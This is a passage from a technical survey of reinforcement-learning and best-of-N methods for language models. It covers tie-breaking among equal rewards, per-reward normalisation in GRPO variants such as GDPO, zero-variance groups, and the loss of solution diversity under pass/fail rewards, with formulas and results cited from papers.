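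According to Beirami and colleagues, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two reference samples are the same output. If ties are broken at random, the same bound holds with the probability that two samples have the same score. Two long samples are rarely identical, so the formula would be accurate for long texts if different outputs always had different scores. But three yes-or-no rewards with equal weights allow only four scores, so two samples have the same score at least a quarter of the time, however long the texts are.

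The error can affect how researchers compare methods. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) forecasts how human ratings change as a policy moves away from the reference distribution, and checks the forecasts up to a distance of 0.10. The formula puts best-of-2 outside this range, at 0.19, but for a pass/fail score with a 90% pass rate, the true distance is only about 0.07, which is within it.

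Ties also lower the win rate, the probability that the selected output beats a fresh reference sample, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$, or 0.80 for N = 4. In the pass/fail example it is 0.72, and even a policy that always passed would reach only 0.75. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) finds the same effect for the average rank of the returned response, which is exactly $N/(N+1)$ without ties and can only fall with them. A win rate lowered by ties doesn't mean that users get worse answers.

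### How many samples are enough

Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model produces an output in the near-optimal set. Each sample misses the set with probability $1-q$, so N independent samples include at least one near-optimal output with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If the scores are accurate, then best-of-N returns a near-optimal output, because no other sample scores higher than the one it picks. This holds even when there is no single best output, regardless of how exact ties are broken.

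With $q=0.01$, 299 samples give a 95% chance of drawing at least one response from the set. This holds even in the earlier example, where the set contains $10^{38}$ responses with a probability of $10^{-40}$ each. Drawing one particular response from the set with the same confidence would take about $3\times10^{40}$ samples.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a related guarantee for 0/1 rewards. The guarantee compares best-of-N with another distribution over outputs, which the sampling distribution needs to cover only approximately. It again doesn't require a unique best output.

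### When reward errors choose among near-ties

Errors in a learned reward model act as a hidden tie-breaking rule among equally good outputs. Suppose the reference model writes each of two equally good answers half the time, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.001 too high. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the optimal policy writes the longer answer only 2% more often than the shorter one. But best-of-4 returns the longer answer whenever at least one of the four samples contains it, which happens 93.75% of the time.

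If every estimated score is within $e$ of the true score, the sample with the highest estimated score has a true score at most $2e$ below that of the best sample. But a reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few rare outputs, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that best-of-N includes one of them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound this risk. They assume that true and estimated rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and they measure the reward model's root-mean-square error, $\varepsilon$, on outputs from the reference model. They then compare best-of-N with any policy that makes no output more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. If N is at least $C$, the expected true reward of best-of-N falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

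$$R\,e^{-N/C}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The comparison policy can be the reference model restricted to the near-optimal set, for which $C=1/q$. Following the argument through for this policy gives a bound on the value gap with explicit constants:

$$\delta+R(1-q)^N+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The second term covers the chance that no sample is near-optimal. The third covers the reward model scoring a near-optimal sample too low, and the last covers it scoring the returned output too high. Best-of-N returns one of its N samples, so it is at most N times as likely to return a given output as a single draw is to produce it. The reward model's mean squared error on the returned outputs is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, which gives the square root.

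For $R=1$, $q=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound rises from about $\delta+0.04$ at N = 700 to about $\delta+0.33$ at N = 100,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows roughly like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with one reward model rose with N and then fell.

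How common such declines are depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) model a continuous score as a bounded true reward plus an independent error. As N grows, the expected true reward of the selected sample approaches its maximum if the errors are Gaussian, but levels off below it if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. If very large errors are even more common, as with a Student-t distribution, selection eventually does no better than picking a sample at random. Gui and colleagues found few such failures on real sets of candidate answers, and all were in code generation.

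One way to limit the damage is to choose randomly among several high-scoring samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, draw N samples and return a random one from the top $N/M$, rounded up, breaking ties at the cutoff randomly. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the method chooses among the top 50, so a tiny scoring error no longer singles out one answer. They prove a bound on the loss in win rate that doesn't get worse as N grows.

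Their theorem is less informative when many outputs have the same true reward. It measures a reward model's error by how often the model and the true reward disagree about which of two samples is better, and it counts half an error when one of the two rewards ties the samples and the other doesn't. Suppose that half of all outputs truly pass, and that a reward model ranks every pass above every fail but gives every output a different score. Best-of-N with this model picks a passing output whenever the samples include one. But half of all pairs truly tie, so the measured error is 0.25, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

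### What the tie-breaking rule changes

If the samples are independent, returning the first of the tied samples gives the same distribution of outputs as choosing one of them at random, because the order of the samples carries no information about their content.

This is no longer true when candidates build on earlier ones. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) studies searches in which each new candidate can draw on feedback from previous rounds. When a baseline scored its candidates on only 7% of the validation tasks, 13 to 16 of the 60 tied for the highest score. The earliest and latest of the tied candidates have different histories, but choosing one instead of the other didn't change the ranking of the methods in the paper.

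Tie-breaking rules that depend on the content of the outputs can have a large effect on which output is returned. The four-output example shows this at equal weights, with the same reference probabilities as before (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1). With N = 4, the three rules below each return D only 0.01% of the time and have the same expected score, just under 0.60.

| Output | Random or first drawn | Most helpful first | Briefest first |
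|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful, long) | 55.6% | 93.8% | 13.0% |
| B (brief, less helpful) | 22.2% | 0.8% | 59.0% |
| C (compromise) | 22.2% | 5.4% | 28.0% |

Average helpfulness is 0.70 under the first rule, 0.88 under the second and 0.46 under the third. As N grows, random tie-breaking keeps the tied outputs in their reference proportions, while one of the other two rules ends up always returning A and the other always returning B.

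Preferring the shortest passing answer has a similar effect on a pass/fail task. If half of the samples pass and passing answers all differ in length, best-of-16 with this rule returns an answer that is, on average, shorter than about 88% of passing answers, compared with 50% under random tie-breaking. Breaking ties by length doesn't change the pass rate, but it increases the distance from the reference model. With N = 4, ranking all outputs by length within each score raises that distance from 0.46 to as much as 0.64, because it leaves no ties.

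A developer may also train a model to imitate best-of-N so that it needs only one sample per answer. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this, assuming that the highest reward is unique or that a well-defined rule breaks ties. A model that imitated the procedure exactly would also reproduce the tie-breaking rule's effects.

The choice between arbitrary tie-breaking rules can change which answer is selected. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines majority votes among 16 sampled answers to questions about videos, where an answer's score is the number of samples that gave it. Of 1,837 votes, 49 ended in a tie, and breaking ties alphabetically instead of by first appearance would have changed the winner in 26 of those 49.

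A second objective can also decide between outputs that nearly tie. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses soft criteria only when two answers' scores on the hard criteria differ by no more than a set tolerance. Applying such a rule to one pair at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose three answers have hard scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, their soft scores rise from the first answer to the third, and the tolerance is 0.05. The second answer beats the first on soft criteria and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on hard criteria. Lexicographic order with slack avoids this because it compares every sample with the highest hard score. With a slack of 0.05, it keeps the first two answers and returns the second, which has the higher soft score.

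Outputs with the same score can still differ in quality. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) generates 60 candidate fixes for a software problem and runs tests on them. Several often get identical results. With the same candidates and tests, breaking ties by majority vote solved 46.0% of the problems, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank the tied candidates solved 45.0%, and using a learned reward model solved 36.4%.

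## Adding rewards before comparing samples: different outputs, same signal

Best-of-N compares sampled outputs to choose one, while GRPO compares them to train the model. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before comparing the outputs. Outputs that passed different checks can then have the same effect on training, and if every output in the group has the same total, the rewards have no effect.

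### From group scores to a training signal

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model to estimate what score to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average. If the scores in the group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal for output $i$, usually called its advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{s_i-m}{\sigma}.$$

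The update tends to make outputs with a positive signal more likely and outputs with a negative signal less likely. Because the signal depends entirely on how an output compares with its group, GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, as Lambert notes.

Suppose two yes-or-no rewards give a group of four outputs the reward vectors (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (0,0). Their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first three outputs all get a signal of 0.58, and the last gets −1.73. The three tied outputs may not be the best possible, since an output that earned both rewards would total 2.

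In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the other outputs in the group stay the same, all reward vectors with the same total give an output the same signal, even when the rewards are continuous. If the weights express what the developer wants, the developer is indifferent between the tied outputs, and equal signals are correct. But if the developer added the rewards only because that was the default, the tie may hide a difference that matters.

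### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that adding rewards first loses too much information. In their example, two yes-or-no rewards score each output in a group of two. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same pair of signals as totals of 0 and 2, although passing both checks is a bigger achievement than passing one. The plain policy gradient would keep this difference because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

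Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, and then adds the results. A final normalisation over the whole training batch stops the signals from growing with the number of rewards. Before that final step, the four outputs get these signals:

| Reward vector | Rewards added first | Rewards normalised separately |
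|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| (0,1), two outputs | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (0,0) | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The output that passed only the first check now leads because fewer outputs in the sample passed that check. The calculation doesn't account for which check matters more, so the numbers would be the same if the first check were for accuracy and the second for brevity, or the other way round.

Separate normalisation is still a weighted sum. Dividing reward $k$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ multiplies its weight by $1/\sigma_k$, and the method recalculates these weights for every group. For a yes-or-no reward with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when nearly all outputs fail or nearly all pass. Of the tied outputs, the one that passed the check with a pass rate further from $1/2$ therefore scores higher, and this can be the easier check.

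For a single yes-or-no reward that a fraction $p$ of outputs pass, *SPPO* (2026) gives the signal as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a fail. Suppose 90% of outputs pass the first check and 50% pass the second. If the two signals are added, an output that passes only the first check gets $0.33-1=-0.67$. One that passes only the second gets $1-3=-2$, mostly because it failed a check that almost all the others passed.

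The changed weights can also reverse the developer's stated preference. Suppose correctness has weight 0.6 and brevity 0.4, and a group of ten answers contains five correct long ones, one wrong short one and four wrong long ones. Under the stated weights, a correct long answer scores 0.6 and the wrong short one scores 0.4. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so each correct answer gets a signal of 0.47 and the wrong short answer gets 0.60.

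Even when each reward is normalised separately, outputs with the same reward vector always get the same signal. So do all the outputs in a group where each passes exactly one of two checks. For example, if three outputs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the normalised rewards are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which add up to zero for every output. Liu and colleagues, however, give this group as an example in which their method produces nonzero signals. With three or more checks, separate normalisation can distinguish between outputs that each pass exactly one.

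### Whether breaking these ties helps

The first experiment in *GDPO* trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools, with separate rewards for the correct call and the correct format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

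This result may be due more to the rewards' different ranges than to ties. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the total. Normalising each reward separately gives format more influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives the same explanation for an experiment in which separate normalisation outperformed normalising the sum, reaching a peak accuracy of 73.0% on GSM8K.

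The mathematics experiments used two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The first was for a correct answer and the second for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
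| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both GRPO and GDPO made responses much shorter, but GDPO lost less accuracy. GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and three models. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. These accuracy results don't fully support the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

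Liu and colleagues also found that the models learned the easy length reward first, and that reducing its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, the 7B model reached 57.7% on AIME under GDPO and 53.3% under GRPO.

The conditional reward also removes the tie between different reward vectors, because a wrong answer can no longer earn the length reward. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 each correspond to exactly one reward vector. GDPO was still more accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks. Since there were no such ties, its advantage in that experiment must come from how it scales the rewards.

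Later comparisons gave mixed results. Ye and colleagues report that separate normalisation improved image captioning. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code. GDPO's average pass rate on four benchmarks was about level with GRPO's for models of up to 3 billion parameters and 1.6 percentage points higher at 7 billion.

Their own method, CorrGRPO, did better than both at every size, reaching 51.5% at 7 billion parameters, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. It keeps the total reward and changes only its divisor, replacing the standard deviation of the total with a quantity based on the correlations between rewards. All outputs in a group share this divisor, so those with equal totals still get the same signal. In the four-output group, the first three would each get 0.27. The gains therefore didn't require separating outputs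 with equal totals.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) is more critical of GDPO. It reports four variants, none of which beat a baseline that used a single combined reward, and attributes this to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. But one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all of the failures are evidence against the idea itself. The paper recommends making the other rewards conditional on correctness, which is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found.

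### When the whole group ties

If all outputs in a group have the same score, the formula for the signal becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the signal to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) adds that a KL penalty, if there is one, still applies. Training on that prompt then only pulls the model back towards the reference model.

A near-tie has the opposite effect, because dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny difference into a full-strength signal. Scores of 0.801, 0.801, 0.801 and 0.800 give signals of 0.58 for the three higher scores and −1.73 for the lowest, the same as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a learned reward model, a difference of 0.001 may be pure noise.

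GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so the signal is zero when all outputs in a group score the same. This is harmless if every output has the highest possible score, because there is nothing better to learn and the zero signal also prevents drift between the tied outputs. It is harmful if every output fails, because the model learns nothing from the prompt where it has the most to gain. It is also harmful if all the answers are correct but unclear and clear ones are possible. A developer has to look at the mean score to tell these cases apart.

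If outputs are scored pass/fail with pass rate $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group get the same score with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With 16 outputs, this probability is 98% at a pass rate of 0.1%, 85% at 1%, and negligible at 50%. A model that fails a prompt 5% of the time still gets an all-correct group 44% of the time, so one such group doesn't mean that the model has mastered the prompt.

### Filtering tied groups or finding a signal in them

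*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. It keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this filter, the share of all-correct groups kept growing during training, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. Adding the filter as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. That was the largest gain from any single change, although the paper added the changes in only one order.

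The filter requires extra sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times more samples for each batch. The DAPO paper argues that this needn't slow training much, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes. In its own run, training reached the same performance sooner with the filter.

*Prompt replay* (2026) reduces the number of tied groups by reusing prompts that recently gave a strong signal. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline but levelled off at about the same value. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling, DAPO's name for its filter, lowered accuracy. However, the version tested there could apparently remove all the correct responses to a prompt and keep the wrong ones, whereas DAPO keeps or discards whole groups.

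Filtering makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help with prompts on which the model always fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and instead varies the number of samples per prompt. At a pass rate of 1%, 16 samples have only a 15% chance of including a success. As with best-of-N, 299 samples would raise that chance to 95%.

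Other methods try to avoid spending computation on tied groups or to get a signal from them. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), GRESO uses earlier rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, while RL-ZVP builds a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. Since the scores in a tied group are equal, any preference RL-ZVP creates within it must come from that uncertainty. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts how randomly the model samples based on each prompt's history, and reports better average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

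### Small differences in reward and slow learning

Training can also stall when scores differ only slightly, or when almost all outputs the policy produces have the same score. In the fixed-list model, the squared length of the gradient is $\sum_y p(y)^2[s(y)-V]^2$. Since $p(y)^2\le p(y)$, this is at most the variance of the score under the policy. So the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the score, however far the policy is from the best output.

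Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a similar bound for neural networks that write one token at a time:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\;\le\;6L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits can respond to a change in its parameters, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the model might write for the prompt.

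In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, many prompts had a low average reward, and their rewards barely varied between outputs. The measurement excluded prompts with an average reward above 0.9, because little variation does no harm there. In one of the three datasets, NarrativeQA, the model before reinforcement learning often continued the text instead of answering the question, so nearly all its outputs were equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards of such prompts less than those of others.

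Poor sampling could have explained these results, so they also trained classifiers with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still progressed very slowly on the low-spread examples, while supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached the maximum. In a simplified linear model, the training time for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, while the time for supervised training grows no faster than $\log(1/\sigma)$.

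On NarrativeQA, higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't help. A round of supervised training beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A shorter round, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, achieved 96% of the full round's reward.

A reward model can cause the same problem even if it ranks every pair of outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. A less accurate reward model can therefore train the policy faster if it gives the policy's likely outputs more widely spread rewards. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

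GRPO's division by the standard deviation can compensate for small differences between sampled scores, but not for a rare success that never appears in the sample.

Adding opposed rewards can itself make the spread of their sum small. In the earlier example, if a policy writes A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, helpfulness and brevity each have a standard deviation of 0.23, but their equally weighted sum has a standard deviation of only 0.09. If the policy stopped writing D, the spread of the sum would be zero. That is harmless if A, B and C are the best outputs available. But if there were also an output with rewards (0.9, 0.9) that the policy almost never wrote, the gradient towards it would be close to zero.

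## Training on pass/fail checks: many correct answers, fewer produced

Developers often train reasoning models with a check that scores an output 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. They can also merge several requirements into one check, which an output passes only if it meets them all. Every output that passes ties for best. Training on such checks usually makes a model correct more often, but also tends to reduce how many different correct answers the model produces.

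### What the check leaves open

Under a 0/1 check, the expected score is the probability of a correct output. Without a penalty, every policy that writes only correct outputs reaches the maximum score of 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as high as one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions.

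With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so the objective gives no incentive to shift probability between them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) starts from this result and examines why some correct answers disappear anyway.

One reason trained models produce fewer of the possible correct answers is that doing so lowers the penalised objective very little. If 80% of the reference model's correct answers use one method and 20% use another, a policy that always uses the first method incurs an extra penalty of $\beta\log(1/0.8)$, or about $0.22\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$ this is about 0.002, the same as losing 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Noise in training can easily outweigh such a small difference.

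### Why training narrows anyway

GRPO updates the model using only the answers in each sampled group. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and each group has eight samples. The first answer will be missing from 6% of groups and the second from 43%. When an answer is missing, its logit stays the same while the logits of the sampled correct answers rise.

Lochab and colleagues calculate that the expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is

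$$\eta\,A^+K\,(p_1-p_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ is the group size and $A^+$ is the training signal that every correct sample receives. This is the sampled counterpart of the drift that exact gradients cause on a fixed list of answers. The formula treats $A^+$ as a constant, although narrowing slows once most groups are entirely correct and give no signal.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated how sampling makes equally likely answers diverge in probability. Their policy had 300 possible responses, of which 40 were correct, in two groups of 20. Each group started with about 48% of the probability. With samples of 8, 16 or 32 responses per update, one group gradually became more likely than the other, and the imbalance was generally worse for smaller samples.

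They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty, some of which started with one group smaller than the other. In 832 trials, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that it contributed less than one response per sample on average. Only 2.6% of these groups recovered within the next 200 updates. These losses came from the training process rather than the objective, because the optimal policy would have kept both groups above that level in every setting. Even in the most uneven setting, the smaller group would have had about 20% of the probability, or 1.6 responses in a sample of eight.

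The penalty pulls a rare answer back only weakly. In the fixed-list model, the penalty's part of the gradient is also proportional to the answer's probability. If a correct answer has fallen from 20% to 0.1% and $\beta$ is 0.01, the gradient that would restore it is less than 0.0001.

A model rarely writes exactly the same long solution twice. Training can still reinforce a method that the model samples often, because its solutions share parameters, and rewarding one can make others that use the same method more likely. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measured how an update that makes one solution more likely changes the probability of another. They used correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and had another language model label the method in each. Updates tended to raise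 the probability of other solutions that used the same method. They either had little effect on the probability of solutions that used different methods or lowered it.

### How much variety models lose

To measure narrowing, researchers have to decide when two correct answers count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programming, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints.

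They measure variety by the probability that two correct responses to a prompt give different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution $c$, this probability is $1-\sum_c q_c^2$. Counting the different correct solutions in a sample would mix up variety and accuracy. A policy that is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions produces an average of 1.14 different correct solutions in eight attempts. A policy that is always right but gives one solution 95% of the time and another 5% of the time produces 1.34. Their variety scores are 0.5 and 0.095, respectively.

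Training Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on the five tasks reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

Larger commercial models also repeat answers. Seven of them answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average variety was 0.232. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters reached 0.570, although it could answer only 27.3% of its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, and all 1,024 were correct, but it produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. On Python problems with several hundred accepted results, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. d'Aliberti and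 colleagues tested the commercial models only as released, so these results don't show how much of the repetition came from training on pass/fail checks.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Across six benchmarks, the share of equations that were unique within a set of eight responses fell by 14% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 17% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This measure also counts equations in wrong answers, so part of the drop may come from a smaller variety of mistakes.

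Huang, Xu and Li report a more serious failure. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, with two related methods, and with GRPO plus each of two penalties, one of them a KL penalty. Under all five methods, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition improved at first but later dropped abruptly. They argue that training concentrates the model on one strategy, while good accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies.

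The second half of this argument doesn't follow for a single problem, because a policy that always writes the same correct solution has perfect accuracy on that problem. Accuracy can fall if the dominant strategy often fails, or if the model stops using a method that other problems need.

They also prove that a KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to $\beta$. The theorem doesn't cover ties, and it can exaggerate the effect of small differences between methods. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, with success rates of 90% and 80%, and $\beta=0.01$. If each method's reward is its success rate and the policy can only choose between methods, the optimal policy uses the better one about 22,000 times as often. But if the policy can also learn to avoid the mistakes within each method, the optimal policy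 keeps the correct solutions in their reference proportions, so it uses the two methods 53% and 47% of the time. A real model probably lies between these cases.

### Matching a target distribution

A developer who wants to keep several correct answers has to decide how often the model should write each one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DMPO, a method that sets a target share for each output in a sampled group. The target for output $i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where $r_i$ is its reward, so outputs with equal rewards get equal targets. DMPO adds a penalty for the squared difference between these targets and the model's actual shares.

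The justification given for the method is that, in the limit, the target of ordinary policy gradient puts all its probability on the single highest-reward output. This assumes that only one output has the highest reward (the uniqueness assumption). If several outputs tie for best, the target in the same limit is uniform over all of them, so the argument doesn't explain why training makes the model produce fewer of the tied answers.

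Equal targets don't always produce equal probabilities either. DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, to avoid putting long texts at a disadvantage. But if two correct texts both average a probability of 0.5 per token, a text of 100 tokens is still about $10^{30}$ times as likely as one of 200. The target also gives wrong answers some weight, 27% in total when rewards are 0 or 1, $\alpha=1$ and half the group is correct. The complete method therefore keeps the GRPO objective, which makes wrong answers less likely.

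In experiments on visual optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, DMPO found valid solutions 61.9% of the time and GRPO 55.7%. The average quality of the solutions, relative to those from standard solvers, was 43.1% for DMPO and 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% for DMPO and 42.5% for GRPO. These results are better evidence that DMPO helps a model search for good solutions than that it preserves equally good ones. None of the figures measures variety directly, and the optimisation tasks gave higher rewards for better solutions, so valid answers often didn't tie.

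### Equal weight on every correct answer

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, aims to make all correct answers equally likely. Let $Z$ be the probability that the policy is correct, $q$ its distribution among correct answers, and $u$ the uniform distribution over them. UCPO maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

Neither term can be above zero. Both are zero only when every output is correct and all correct outputs are equally likely, so this policy is the only optimum for any positive $\tau$.

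UCPO keeps the total training signal for the correct samples in a group unchanged, but gives more of it to the ones the model is less likely to produce. It uses the model's own probabilities for this, whereas inverse probability scaling counts repeats within the group.

A uniform distribution over individual correct texts is a poor target. Any correct solution can be padded with harmless sentences, and there are far more long texts than short ones, so a uniform policy would mostly write padded solutions close to the length limit. A uniform distribution over methods makes more sense. Lochab and colleagues interpret the target this way when they explain the collapse, but the training weights use the probabilities of individual texts.

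They also claim that a small enough entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, has the same unique optimum. This is true only in the limit as the bonus's strength $\tau$ goes to zero. For any positive $\tau$, the optimal policy makes each correct output $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as each wrong one, so wrong outputs always keep some probability. If wrong texts outnumber correct ones by $10^{100}$ to 1, the optimal policy produces a correct output only about half the time at $\tau=0.004343$. UCPO avoids this problem because its second term applies only to the correct answers.

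The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

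UCPO had the highest pass@64 of the seven methods compared for all three models. The smallest model lost two percentage points of single-attempt accuracy. The largest gain the paper highlights, from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024, is three more problems out of 30. Among correct solutions, the measure of unique equations rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average.

### Replaying solutions that the model has stopped writing

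Reweighting can't help a correct answer that is missing from the sample. Replay methods store correct answers and keep training on them, even if the model no longer writes them.

d'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each solution the first time that the model finds it, then train on all the saved solutions for a prompt equally often. When they instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, it recovered about 0.6 fewer colourings per graph. Equal replay doesn't quite mean equal probability, because the method divides each example's loss by its length. If replay were the only objective, an example half as long as another would end up twice as likely.

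The combination of replay with MaxRL, an existing training objective, is called Re:Max. On ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times the effective number of different solutions. Some of this gain may come from MaxRL, but adding replay to either MaxRL or Dr. GRPO improved both accuracy and variety on average for three sizes of model. Averaged over the five tasks, replay also did better on both measures than eight other training methods, including UCPO.

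A KL penalty can preserve only the variety the reference model already has, while replay can preserve only solutions the model has found. Averaged over three tasks, the penalty gave lower accuracy than replay at the same level of variety. But it did better than replay on the Python and ingredient tasks, because the reference model was already varied enough there.

Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), a method by Li, Galhotra and Cardie, is designed to preserve the original model's solutions, not to make them equally likely. Before training, it samples 128 answers to each problem and stores up to three correct ones that differ in meaning. It replays a stored solution only if training has made that solution less likely on average than in the original model, and it concentrates on the tokens whose probability has fallen.

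| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Unique equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.513 |
| 0.5B, GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.442 |
| 0.5B, TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.484 |
| 1.5B, before training | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 |
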